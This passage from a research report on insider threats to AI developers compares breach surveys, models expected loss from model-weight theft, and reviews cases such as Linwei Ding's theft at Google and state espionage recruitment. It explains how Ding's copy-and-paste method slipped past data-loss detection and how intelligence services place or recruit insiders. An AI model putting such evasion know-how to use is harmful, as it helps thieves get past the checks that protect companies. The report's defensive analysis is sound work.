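IBM's figures are the least useful for separating types of insider. According to AICPA & CIMA's *Recent trends in cybersecurity*, IBM's 2025 edition attributes 51% of breaches to malicious attacks, 26% to human error and 23% to IT failure. The 51% includes both outside attackers and criminal insiders.

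The surveys and breach datasets contain almost nothing about coerced insiders. The Ponemon Institute's three types do not include them, and Verizon does not list coercion among the motives for misuse. Verizon does cite data from the firm NetClean on almost 270,000 work computers, which found that about 1 in 500 employees had used a work device to view extremist, exploitative or similarly compromising material. Such people may be easier to blackmail, but the figure does not show that any of them were.

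### Why the headline shares disagree

The Ponemon Institute attributes 27% of insider incidents to malicious insiders, while Verizon attributes about 3% of all breaches to them. Most of the gap comes from the different denominators, because outside criminals cause most breaches. The table compares only careless and malicious insiders, using percentages calculated from the two publications.

| Way of counting | Careless | Malicious or misuse |
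|---|---|---|
| Ponemon Institute, without credential theft | 66% | 34% |
| Verizon, breaches | 70% | 30% |
| Verizon, incidents | 61% | 39% |
| Verizon, breaches, with convenience cases counted as careless | 88% | 12% |

The sources nearly agree on the first two rows, but this is partly a coincidence. The Ponemon Institute counts people who ignore security policy as negligent, so it would put most of Verizon's convenience cases in its careless group. Moving them there would reduce Verizon's malicious share to about 12%, assuming that the cases with a known motive are typical of the rest. The two sources' malicious shares would then differ by a factor of almost three.

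Counting only breaches, rather than all incidents, makes deliberate insiders look rarer. Nearly all the errors in Verizon's data led to a confirmed disclosure, compared with two-thirds of the misuse cases. Counting only breaches also omits sabotage that exposes no data.

Verizon's "human element" figure, 62% of breaches, measures unintentional human contributions. It is often confused with the share caused by internal actors, which is 12%. The 62% includes breaches in which outsiders deceive people, such as when an employee clicks on a criminal's link, and these don't count toward the 12%. It excludes deliberate acts by insiders, such as an engineer stealing files.

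Changes from year to year are even less reliable than the shares. The internal share fell from 18% to 12% between the last two editions, but Verizon had also begun collecting more data in bulk on extortion campaigns and ransomware gangs. Suppose a dataset holds 11,000 breaches, 2,000 of them (18%) by insiders. Adding 6,000 ransomware attacks would lower the share to 12% even if insider behavior didn't change. Verizon attributes some of the recent decline in misuse to changes in who contributes data.

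### Cost and time to contain

The Ponemon Institute puts the average cost at $747,107 for a negligent incident, $742,125 for a malicious one and $842,462 for credential theft. Malicious incidents are the cheapest, but by a trivial margin. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), by contrast, breaches that began with a malicious insider were the most expensive for the second year running, at an average of $4.92 million. Supply-chain breaches cost only $10,000 less on average, so that ranking also deserves little weight.

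The same research firm did the fieldwork for both studies, but its two figures for malicious insiders differ by a factor of more than six, probably because one study includes any material incident and the other includes only breaches of several thousand records. BetaNews' *Insider breaches hit 61 percent of enterprises* reports that a third Ponemon study, for the security firm OPSWAT, found an average of $2.7 million for breaches involving files. The definition of an incident appears to affect the average far more than the type of insider does.

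Organisations have an average of 6.3 malicious incidents a year, at a total cost of $4.7 million, but the Ponemon Institute's own summary mistakenly gives that total as the average cost of one incident. The equivalent annual totals are $10.3 million for negligence and $4.5 million for credential theft, or $19.5 million for all three types. Security Management reported that the average breach costs $6 million, but IBM gives that figure for attacks in which criminals used AI, and $4.99 million for breaches in general.

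These are mainly the costs of dealing with an incident. The Ponemon Institute includes investigation, containment, repairs, lost revenue and disruption, with technology making up 30% of the total. None of its cost categories covers what the stolen information is worth to the person who took it. The total could therefore leave out most of the damage when an engineer takes a valuable design to a competitor, though the omission matters little when a clerk misdirects a payroll file.

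Organisations in the Ponemon Institute's study took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident, down from 81 in the previous study, and contained only 13% within 30 days. IBM's figure of 247 days consists of 183 days to identify a breach and 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The 64 days are the better comparison if Ponemon starts counting at discovery. Breaches in which attackers copied data to removable media took 258 days, according to Security Management, partly because malware scans and checks on incoming traffic do not detect them. Verizon's sections on errors and misuse give neither costs nor containment times.

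Slower containment is associated with higher costs. In the Ponemon Institute study, the average cost was $14.2 million when containment took under 30 days and $21.9 million when it took over 90 days. Some of that difference may arise because serious incidents take longer to contain. Even containment in under 30 days would usually be too slow to protect model weights, since an insider could copy them within hours.

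### Differences between industries

Healthcare and pharmaceutical companies had the highest insider costs in the Ponemon Institute study, at an average of $28.8 million a year, followed by technology and software companies at $24.2 million. Organisations with more than 75,000 staff spent $28.4 million on average, while those with fewer than 500 spent $8.9 million, which is far more per employee.

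Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) gives the share of breaches that involved an internal actor in each industry:

| Industry | Internal actors |
|---|---|
| Public administration | 44% |
| Education | 22% |
| Healthcare | 19% |
| Finance and insurance | 12% |
| Information | 11% |
| Manufacturing | 5% |
| Professional services | 3% |
| Retail | 1% |

Verizon attributes much of government bodies' high share to misdirected mail, because they send so much of it, although intentional mishandling also contributes. The high share does not necessarily mean that they employ less honest people. Verizon also warns that reporting rules differ between industries, and an industry that must disclose every misdirected letter will appear to have careless staff.

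An AI developer could fit into either the "information" category, which includes software publishers, or "professional services", which includes scientific research companies. The choice would change the expected share of internal breaches from 11% to 3%, which is a good reason not to apply either figure to a particular company.

IBM's industry figures cover breaches of every kind. Breaches cost most in healthcare, at $6.64 million each according to SecureWorld, while IBM gives $6.3 million for financial services and $5.2 million for energy. IBM also found that more than 20% of organisations had a breach that targeted AI models or applications, usually caused by compromised plug-ins, applications and interfaces, or by badly configured cloud services. The sample spans 17 industries, so most of these victims were presumably companies that use AI, and few if any would have had frontier weights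 to lose.

One finding in Verizon's data applies more directly to algorithmic insights. Software that monitors company devices for unauthorized transfers recorded 858,440 events in which employees sent material to outside AI services. Source code was the most common type of material, and 3.2% of the events, or about 27,000, involved research or technical documentation. Verizon does not count these events as breaches because they are alerts about broken rules. But they show how an employee who means no harm could reveal the kind of know-how that AI developers try to protect. AI companies have also exposed information through carelessness.

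### Commercial interests

DTEX, which sponsors the Ponemon Institute's insider study, sells insider-risk products. On its page for the *2026 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* (2026), DTEX advertises that companies with an insider-risk programme avoid seven incidents a year and save $8.2 million. The study also attributes savings of $5.1 million to software that analyses users' behaviour. Companies that buy such software may differ from those that don't in many other ways, such as overall security spending, so these savings are not reliable estimates of what the products achieve.

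The sponsor is a security vendor and benefits from a large total, but it can sell monitoring software to catch careless staff as well as thieves, so its interest is a weaker reason to doubt the split between types than to doubt the total. *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (Ponemon, 2026) advises companies to prioritize negligence because it causes most incidents. If the average costs are right, the three types cost about the same per incident, so that advice makes sense for an ordinary company.

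IBM and Verizon sell security services as well. Verizon draws on a wide range of contributors, which somewhat limits the influence of any one company's interests, and it publishes its rules for including cases. Opinion surveys are weaker evidence than any of the three because they measure worry, which vendors' publicity may influence. Gurucul, another security vendor, reports in its *2026 Insider Risk Report* (2026) that 74% of organisations ranked negligent insiders as a top concern and 59% ranked malicious ones.

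### Frequency and expected loss

Expected loss, the chance of an incident multiplied by the damage it would do, accounts for both how often each type of insider threat occurs and how much harm it does. Ranking the types by number of incidents would put carelessness first at almost any company, but that ranking is sensible only if incidents of each type do similar damage. At an AI developer, the damage could range from a few hours of an administrator's time to the loss of the company's most valuable model.

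Suppose an AI developer has 100 careless incidents a year, which cost $0.7 million each and $70 million in total. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance each year that an insider steals the weights of its best model, and that the theft would do $20 billion of damage. The expected loss from theft is then $200 million a year, almost three times the loss from carelessness. These numbers are illustrative, although the $0.7 million is close to the Ponemon Institute average.

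The result depends heavily on the 1%, which nobody has measured:

| Yearly chance of theft (illustrative) | Expected loss from theft | Compared with $70 million from carelessness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $2 million | One thirty-fifth |
| 0.1% | $20 million | Less than a third |
| 0.35% | $70 million | Equal |
| 1% | $200 million | Nearly three times |
| 5% | $1 billion | Fourteen times |

No incident survey can settle whether the chance of theft is closer to 0.1%, which would make carelessness the greater concern, or to 1%, which would make theft the greater concern.

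The $20 billion is almost as uncertain. It is far more than the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to train a frontier model, so it must include other damage, such as a lost lead over competitors or harm to the public from misuse of the model. A company may not pay for harm to the public. If it counted only its own losses, at $500 million, a 1% yearly chance of theft would cost it an average of $5 million a year, and theft would cost more than carelessness only if that chance exceeded 14%. On the other hand, 100 careless incidents is a high figure. The Ponemon Institute found 13.8 at an average organisation. At that rate, carelessness would cost about $10 million, the same as a 0.05% chance of a $20 billion theft.

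The example may also understate the risk from carelessness. The $0.7 million average describes ordinary incidents, but a careless employee could occasionally give an outsider a route to the weights, as could a deceived one. If only one careless incident in 10,000 led to a $20 billion theft, 100 such incidents a year would produce a 1% yearly chance of theft and add another $200 million of expected loss. The risk of rare, severe losses is therefore also a reason to consider honest staff, especially those whose mistakes could expose the most valuable systems.

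A company can set its security budget by comparing how much loss each measure would prevent. Training that stopped a fifth of the careless incidents in the original example would save $14 million a year. A control that halved the chance of theft would save $100 million if that chance were 1%, but only $10 million if it were 0.1%.

### Undetected theft and rare, extreme losses

Like the studies of caught spies, these surveys omit incidents that nobody noticed. Careless incidents are often easier to notice than theft, because the recipient of a misdirected letter may complain, and security researchers often find open data stores and try to contact the owner. Verizon reports that many misuse cases were discovered only because the employer reviewed someone's activity when they resigned. Employers that don't do these reviews will tend to report fewer thefts.

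Surveys could misstate the share of each type of incident if companies detect some types more often than others. Suppose companies have 100 careless incidents and 50 thefts, and notice 80% of the careless incidents but only 20% of the thefts. A survey would record 80 careless incidents and 10 thefts, making theft 11% of the total when its true share is a third. These detection rates are invented, and the real ones can't be calculated from a survey of known incidents.

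Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who contributed an appendix to Verizon's report, warns against reading its percentages as probabilities. An attack enters the dataset only if it succeeds, somebody notices it, and a sufficiently detailed record reaches a contributor. He advises companies to treat the published figures as a baseline and adjust them using their own history and security test results. An AI developer can do this for phishing, which happens often enough to leave a record, but not for theft of its model weights.

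Averages also barely reflect rare losses. IBM's sample includes no breach of more than 115,380 records, and a theft of weights might involve no customer records, so it would have no obvious place in the study. Even a survey designed to measure such thefts would cover too few frontier developers to estimate their rate well. If ten developers operated for ten years, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing its weights to an insider, there would be a 37% chance that none of them did. If the yearly chance were 0.1%, the chance of no thefts would be 90%. A decade without a theft would therefore favour the lower estimate by only about 2.5 to 1. If the developers noticed only half of all thefts, a decade with no known theft would favour it by about 1.6 to 1.

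## Documented cases at AI developers: deliberate theft and careless exposure

No survey covers enough frontier developers to estimate how often insiders steal from them, so individual cases are the most direct evidence. The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of stealing designs for the company's AI data centres. Most of the other cases are lawsuits that never went to trial or accidental exposures.

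### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on the software that manages large groups of AI chips. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded 1,255 internal documents, about 14,000 pages, to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors charged 105 of them as trade secrets, according to Courthouse News Service's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts these into seven categories. They cover Google's own AI chips (TPUs), its systems built from graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, but not model weights.

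Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's intranet into the Apple Notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded the PDFs. Google's software for detecting confidential files leaving the network relied partly on contextual details such as a document's author and the folder it came from. Matt Linton of Google's security team testified that copying and pasting had removed those details, The Wire China reported from the trial. The software also recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day across the company, so the 129 PDFs Ding uploaded on the first day did not stand out.

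Google had other controls that should have caught Ding later. The indictment describes an alert for when an employee's door badge and internet connection are in different places, and automatic limits on network access for staff travelling in China. In December 2023, while Ding was in China, his intern scanned his badge at a Google building on three days, and nobody at Google noticed the mismatch at the time. The intern testified that Ding had not told her he was raising money for a company, and that colleagues fairly often scanned each other's badges after Google required staff to return to the office. She resembles an unwitting insider, except that another insider misled her.

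Ding had been talking to a recruiter in China since August 2020. In May 2022 he had a video call with Yuan Ye, chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu, and the uploads began that month. Rongshu formally offered him the job of chief technology officer in June, at about $14,800 a month. He spent the following winter in China, where he met investors for Rongshu, and left the start-up in April 2023. He then founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology to build software for managing clusters of AI chips. Google did not know about his role at either company.

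The Wire China reports that in August 2022, Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal library. Ding replied that once a person had left a job, confidentiality applied to the documents but not to knowledge. Trade-secret law can also protect information that someone only remembers, but an employer would find such a case much harder to prove without files like the PDFs that investigators found in Ding's case.

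### How Google found out

Google first caught Ding after he copied 66 more files to a second personal account on 2 December 2023, a much smaller upload than his earlier ones. Some of the files contained information about other employees, which made the security team suspect that he was leaving and might poach colleagues. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted all the confidential material he held, and Fuller closed the case. Fuller did not know about the earlier uploads, although they were already in Google's logs.

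Three weeks later someone outside Google told the company that Ding had presented Zhisuan at an investors' event in Beijing that November. In one of his slides, he had offered to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Google suspended his access, searched his past activity and found the uploads. Ding had already resigned and had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January 2024. The FBI searched his home on 6 January.

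Many companies review an employee's last month of activity when the employee resigns. In his case, that review would have found the 66 files but missed the other 1,255, which he had uploaded at least seven months before he resigned. The delay also counts against the prediction, drawn from the older CERT cases, that thieves tend to take material within a month of leaving, although about half the thieves in those cases did not.

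### Verdict, partial acquittal and sentence

After an 11-day trial, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria later threw out all seven espionage counts, on 20 August 2026, but left the theft convictions in place.

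Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The prosecution's evidence was that Ding had listed state-owned companies as prospective customers and had applied to a government talent programme with a promise to help China build computing infrastructure. But that evidence dated from November and December 2023, and the main uploads had ended in May. To get around this, prosecutors argued that Ding committed a second theft when he downloaded the same files to his own computer in December. At a hearing before the ruling, Chhabria doubted that a person could steal what he had already stolen, and called it "too great a leap" to infer Ding's intentions in the spring from his dealings in November.

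The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anybody. His lawyers said they were personal notes to help him remember his work, and a defence expert testified that nobody could plausibly rebuild Google's system from the 105 documents. The jury still found that he had stolen the documents, and the judge agreed that the evidence supported that finding.

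On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. Reports of the fine differ. It was $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), but $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). The defence had asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss (MLex, *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*, 2026). The sentence and the restitution are not good measures of what the designs were worth, because a court can compensate only proven losses.

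The US government still treats the case as a national security matter. In October 2026 it sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions are an executive decision and do not revive the espionage counts. Ding is appealing his remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

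Ding was therefore a malicious insider who committed theft using access his job gave him. He was probably a self-starting insider. Rongshu was courting him when he began copying, but there is no public evidence that Yuan or anyone else had asked for files by then. He also resembles the "entitled independent" in the CERT study by Moore and colleagues, an insider who takes material from his own area of work to a new job or business. One prosecutor told the jury that Ding "wanted more in his career than what he had".

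### Lawsuits over staff who changed employers

The other prominent cases of alleged theft involve xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and former staff who moved or planned to move to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers. Its *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of breaking his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, violating California's computer-access law and committing fraud. xAI alleged that he took secrets about its Grok models to bring to OpenAI, and that he resigned three days after selling shares in xAI.

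Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports that xAI claimed Li had admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he stole secrets and tried to cover his tracks. Such an admission would be strong evidence, but this description of it comes from the company that is suing him, and a reader would need the document itself to know exactly what he conceded.

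Five days after xAI sued Li, a federal judge signed a temporary restraining order against him (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, 2025). Such orders are meant to prevent harm while a case continues. In granting one, a judge may consider how strong the plaintiff's case looks but does not decide whether the defendant is liable, so the order is not a finding that Li stole anything.

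In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, claiming that its rival was behind a series of thefts. The suit concerned eight employees who had left for OpenAI around the same time. xAI accused two of them of stealing source code while they were in contact with an OpenAI recruiter, but it did not allege that the recruiter had told them to steal it, according to Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed*. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Reuters' *US judge dismisses xAI trade-secrets lawsuit against rival OpenAI for now* (2026).

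xAI tried again in March with more detail about how OpenAI had hired Li. Lin dismissed the new version in June and did not allow another. In her view xAI had presented routine parts of hiring, such as asking a candidate about past projects, as attempts to obtain secrets, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports. Otherwise, she reasoned, employers could face a lawsuit whenever they asked about an applicant's past work.

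These rulings cleared OpenAI of the claims but did not decide whether any of the eight took anything. At that stage a judge considers only whether the alleged facts, if true, would make the defendant liable. xAI maintained that OpenAI had induced the thefts, which would in effect make the departing employees recruited insiders rather than self-starting ones. The claims failed because Lin found that the facts xAI alleged did not support that accusation.

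In September 2025 Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, sued its competitor Mercor and a former employee who had moved there, alleging that he had taken more than 100 confidential documents about customers. The employee said publicly that he had old files in a personal cloud account and had not used them. If that is true, he was careless about what he kept when he left, and his case differs from theft mainly in intent.

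### Accidental exposures

In 2023 the security firm Wiz found that Microsoft researchers had exposed 38 terabytes of internal data while trying to share image-recognition models. They had posted a download link on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the link opened an entire storage account instead of the intended files. The account held backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The link also let anyone change or delete files, so an attacker could have tampered with models that other people were downloading. The link had been online for almost three years when Wiz reported it in June, and Microsoft disabled it within days. Microsoft said the link had exposed no customer data.

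This one link exposed about nineteen times as much data as the weights of a trillion-parameter model would occupy. The account did not hold a frontier model's weights, but the same mistake could have been made on an account that did.

Anthropic accidentally exposed internal material twice within about a week in March 2026. The system behind its website made uploaded files public by default, and staff had left nearly 3,000 unpublished items where outsiders could find them, including a draft announcement of a new model, Claude Mythos. Then, in a routine update of its programming tool Claude Code, Anthropic included a debugging file from which readers could reconstruct around half a million lines of the tool's source code. The release did not include any model weights, but users copied the code widely before Anthropic could have it removed. Anthropic blamed human error for both exposures.

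In 2025 an xAI employee mistakenly posted a key on GitHub that gave access to dozens of the company's private models. GitGuardian, a firm that searches public code for exposed passwords and keys, warned the employee in early March, but the key still worked at the end of April. Anyone with the key could query the models but not download their weights. Earlier, in January 2025, the security firm Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' conversations and some secret keys.

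CISA distinguishes accidents from negligence. Choosing the wrong setting for a link is an accident that better defaults could prevent. Leaving a key active for weeks after a warning is closer to negligence, though the company shares the blame if only one employee received the warning. In either case, the employees needed no motive, and a background check would have found nothing.

### Weights leaked by people outside the developer

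The best-known leaks of model weights came from copies that developers had given to other people. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them. The largest model had 65 billion parameters, or about 130 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Nobody has publicly identified the person responsible. An approved researcher is the most likely source, but someone could also have obtained access under a false pretext or taken a researcher's copy.

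In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Other users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a model from Mistral, a French developer. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic" employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of one of Mistral's older models. He said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help show a file's origin. Mistral did not demand its removal, and Mensch jokingly suggested that the uploader might credit the company.

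Whoever leaked these models probably knew they were breaking the terms of access. If customers and licensed researchers count as insiders, that makes the leakers malicious insiders in the sense used here, even if they wished the developer no harm. Partners' staff do count, so the Mistral case fits fairly well. An academic who only downloads a model is a more doubtful case, because they never had access to Meta's own systems.

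The two leaks do not contradict the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights, because both developers had already let the weights leave their control. Meta's screening of applicants kept LLaMA from leaking for about a week, and Meta could not retrieve the copies afterwards. Companies that keep their best weights on their own servers avoid this risk, but they take on some of it again if they let a cloud provider or government customer run the model on separate machines.

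### The cases compared

| Case | Type | Apparent motive | Asset | Method | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google, 2022–2023 | Malicious (convicted of theft) | Own company in China | Chip and data-centre designs | Notes, PDFs, personal cloud account | Outside tip, then log search |
| Li, xAI, 2025 | Malicious (alleged) | Job at OpenAI | Secrets about Grok | Copying before resigning (alleged) | Found by xAI |
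| Other xAI leavers, 2025 | Malicious (alleged) | Jobs at OpenAI | Source code | Copying before leaving (alleged) | Found by xAI |
| Microsoft, 2020–2023 | Accidental | None | Backups, passwords, messages | Storage link that was too broad | Security firm |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | Accidental or negligent | None | Logs, conversations, keys | Database without a password | Security firm |
| xAI key, 2025 | Accidental, then negligent | None | Access to private models | Key in public code | Security firm |
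| Anthropic website, 2026 | Accidental | None | Unpublished documents | Files public by default | Outsiders |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Accidental | None | Source code | Debugging file in an update | Outside researcher |
| LLaMA, Meta, 2023 | Probably malicious, outside recipient | Unknown | Weights | Public download link | Publication |
| Mistral, 2024 | Malicious, customer's employee | Enthusiasm, according to Mistral | Weights of an older model | Upload to a public site | Users compared answers |

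The employees who deliberately took material, or allegedly did, were all leaving for another company. They took designs and code, not model weights. This fits the expectation that departing staff would take secrets with them and that their reward would be a better job or a stake in a business. The cases provide no evidence that indebted researchers sell files to strangers, but a secret sale for cash would be much harder to notice than a new job at a well-known rival.

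The methods required very little skill. Ding used a note-taking program and a personal cloud account, and the people behind the accidental exposures used links, websites and software updates in roughly the way their employers intended. Software that looks for hacking tools would have missed all of these cases. A limit on how much one person can copy from the intranet might have stopped Ding, but it would also have inconvenienced engineers who take detailed notes for their work.

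Outsiders discovered most of the incidents in the table, but the table probably makes internal monitoring look worse than it is. A security firm gains customers by announcing what it finds, while a company that notices its own open database can close it without telling anyone. Ding's case is stronger evidence of weak monitoring, because Google's investigators had to explain under oath at trial what their systems had missed.

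Ten cases cannot show how often theft or careless exposure happens, and only one ended in a criminal conviction. Lawsuits are also a skewed sample of disputes between employers. California does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a trade-secret claim is one of the few legal options left to a company losing staff. xAI was also already in a bitter dispute with OpenAI when it sued.

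Ding might well have escaped notice if he had not advertised his experience at Google to a hall full of investors and on the incubator's website while he still worked there. A more discreet engineer who copied the same files, waited seven months and resigned to join an unremarkable start-up would probably not appear in any table of documented cases.

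## State espionage files: placed agents and recruited employees

Ding seems to have decided for himself which files to take and when. A state intelligence service that wants a company's secrets can place an agent there or recruit a current employee. Most public knowledge of both methods comes from court files and official announcements, which mainly describe operations that went wrong.

### How a placed agent gets in

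A placed agent first needs a cover, meaning a name, a work history and documents that will pass a background check. The agent then applies, passes the interviews and the check, and joins whichever team has a vacancy. New staff rarely start with access to the most valuable systems, so the agent may have to do the job well for months or years before reaching anything worth stealing. Meanwhile, the agent and the sponsor must keep in touch without anyone noticing.

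A convincing cover used to take years to build. In 2022 the Dutch intelligence service AIVD announced that it had exposed Sergey Cherkasov, a Russian military intelligence officer whom the International Criminal Court in The Hague had accepted as an intern. He had spent about a decade living as a Brazilian named Viktor Muller Ferreira and had earned a master's degree in the United States under that name. Dutch officials turned him away when he arrived in the country, so he never started the internship.

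An intelligence service can also pick someone with a genuine identity and steer them towards a sensitive job. Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese engineering student in Chicago, bought background reports on eight people for China's Ministry of State Security, which was looking for recruits. He later joined the US Army Reserve and told an undercover FBI agent that, once he had citizenship and a security clearance, he would apply to the CIA, the FBI or NASA. The FBI arrested him in 2018, before he had done so, and a jury convicted him in 2022.

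North Korea has made placement much easier. Its IT workers, many based in China or Russia, apply for remote software jobs using stolen or borrowed American identities. An accomplice in the United States receives the company's laptop and keeps it running at home, so the worker appears to be logging in from there. Christina Chapman ran one such "laptop farm" from her house in Arizona. US prosecutors said the scheme used the identities of 68 Americans, reached 309 companies and earned more than $17 million. Chapman pleaded guilty, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. Workers in the same scheme also applied to two government agencies, with little success.

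Most of these workers take the jobs for the salary. United Nations experts have estimated that they earn North Korea between $250 million and $600 million a year. Many do the work they were hired for, but they can also take anything their logins give them access to. In January 2025 the FBI warned that some had copied their employers' code and demanded money for it after being discovered. Later that year, prosecutors alleged that another scheme had gained access to export-controlled files at a Californian defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment.

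In 2024, the security training firm KnowBe4 described how one such applicant got past its checks. The firm held four video interviews for a software engineering job on its internal AI team and ran a background check, which came back clean because the applicant was using a real American's identity. The new employee began loading malware as soon as the company laptop was switched on, and KnowBe4 noticed and cut off the machine within about half an hour. An agent who did ordinary engineering work for the first few months might have avoided such early detection.

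AI developers attract these applicants too. Anthropic says in the prospectus for its 2026 share offering that people using false identities have targeted the company. This describes something that has happened, unlike many of the risks in prospectuses, which tend to list every conceivable danger because investors can sue over omissions. It is evidence of attempts, but not that a placed agent has reached model weights. An employer can defeat the simplest version of this deception by requiring new staff to show their documents and collect their laptops in person. That would not stop someone like Ji, who used his real identity.

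### How a recruiter wins over an employee

Recruitment starts with spotting, in which an intelligence officer looks for people with the right access. Professional networking sites make this easy. Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty in 2020 to working for Chinese intelligence, posted job advertisements for a fake consulting company and received more than 400 CVs, mostly from American military and government staff with security clearances.

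The officer then assesses the candidates, looking for debts, grievances, vanity or relatives abroad. The first approach usually looks like ordinary professional contact, such as an invitation to speak or a small consulting job. The officer's requests are harmless at first but gradually extend to confidential information. The officer keeps the arrangement going with payment or pressure, and can later use each payment as leverage against the employee.

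Xu Yanjun, the Ministry of State Security officer who supervised Ji, followed almost exactly this sequence with an engineer at GE Aviation, the American jet engine maker. In March 2017 an official at a university in Nanjing invited the engineer to give a technical talk. The engineer went that summer and met Xu, who used a false name and posed as a member of a science association. The hosts paid the engineer's travel costs and a $3,500 fee. By early 2018 Xu was asking for design specifications and then for a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop.

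The FBI had identified the engineer by then and persuaded him to cooperate. He sent Xu material under its direction and suggested a meeting in Europe. Belgian police arrested Xu when he arrived in April 2018. A jury convicted Xu in 2021 of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets. The convictions do not establish that GE's technology reached China. Xu received a 20-year prison sentence, but the United States released him in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

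Evidence at the trial also showed that Xu had recruited two employees at the Suzhou site of Safran, a French engine maker. In January 2014, one of them put malware on the laptop of a visiting French colleague. The employee had no access to the designs Xu wanted, but only needed to reach the computer of someone who did.

Saudi Arabia's recruitment of Twitter staff worked much faster. Ahmad Abouammo managed the company's relations with prominent users in the Middle East. In December 2014 an adviser to the Saudi royal family gave him a luxury watch in London, and within about a week he was looking up the email address and telephone number behind an anonymous account that criticised the royal family. He later received two payments of $100,000 through a Lebanese bank account in his father's name. In 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo of acting as an unregistered foreign agent and of other offences.

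Prosecutors accuse a second employee, the engineer Ali Alzabarah, of doing this on a much larger scale. They say he met the same adviser in Washington in 2015 and then looked up the data of more than 6,000 users in about six months, though his work maintaining the site did not require it. Twitter confronted him that December and put him on leave. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day, so no court has tried the charges.

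### Cost, delay, detection and access

| | Placed agent | Recruited employee |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Very high for a lifelong cover, low for a remote worker with a stolen identity | An officer's time, travel, gifts and payments |
| Delay | Months or years between applying and useful access | Between a week and about a year after first contact |
| Main moments of risk | Background check, first weeks in the job | The approach, then the copying |
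| Access | Starts low and depends on the vacancy | Already in place, and the reason for the approach |
| Reliability | The sponsor knows the agent's loyalties | The employee may refuse, report the approach or change sides |

A service can reach a particular team more easily by recruiting an employee than by placing an agent, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the service wants someone on a team of 50 in a company of 5,000. If each applicant has a 5% chance of a job and new staff join teams in proportion to their size, the service would need about 2,000 applicants, on average, to place one on that team. Applying to the team directly would improve the odds, but a team with valuable secrets probably also has the hardest interviews. A service that recruits existing employees can start with a list of the 50 people already on the team.

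Recruiters have a different problem, because anyone who refuses them can report the approach. If one employee in 20 would agree, a recruiter can expect about 19 refusals first. If a fifth of those who refuse tell the company's security team, the chance that all 19 refusals go unreported is only 1.4%, compared with 83% if one in 100 does. This is the practical reason for the university talks and consulting fees, since an engineer who turns down a trip to Nanjing has nothing obvious to report. Some AI developers have hired former intelligence officers who would recognise the pattern, but only if the engineer mentioned the invitation to them.

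### Abdulrahman Alfozan and OpenAI

The case most relevant to AI developers has not yet gone to trial. On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at OpenAI, and the company dismissed him the same day. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign government, and he has pleaded not guilty.

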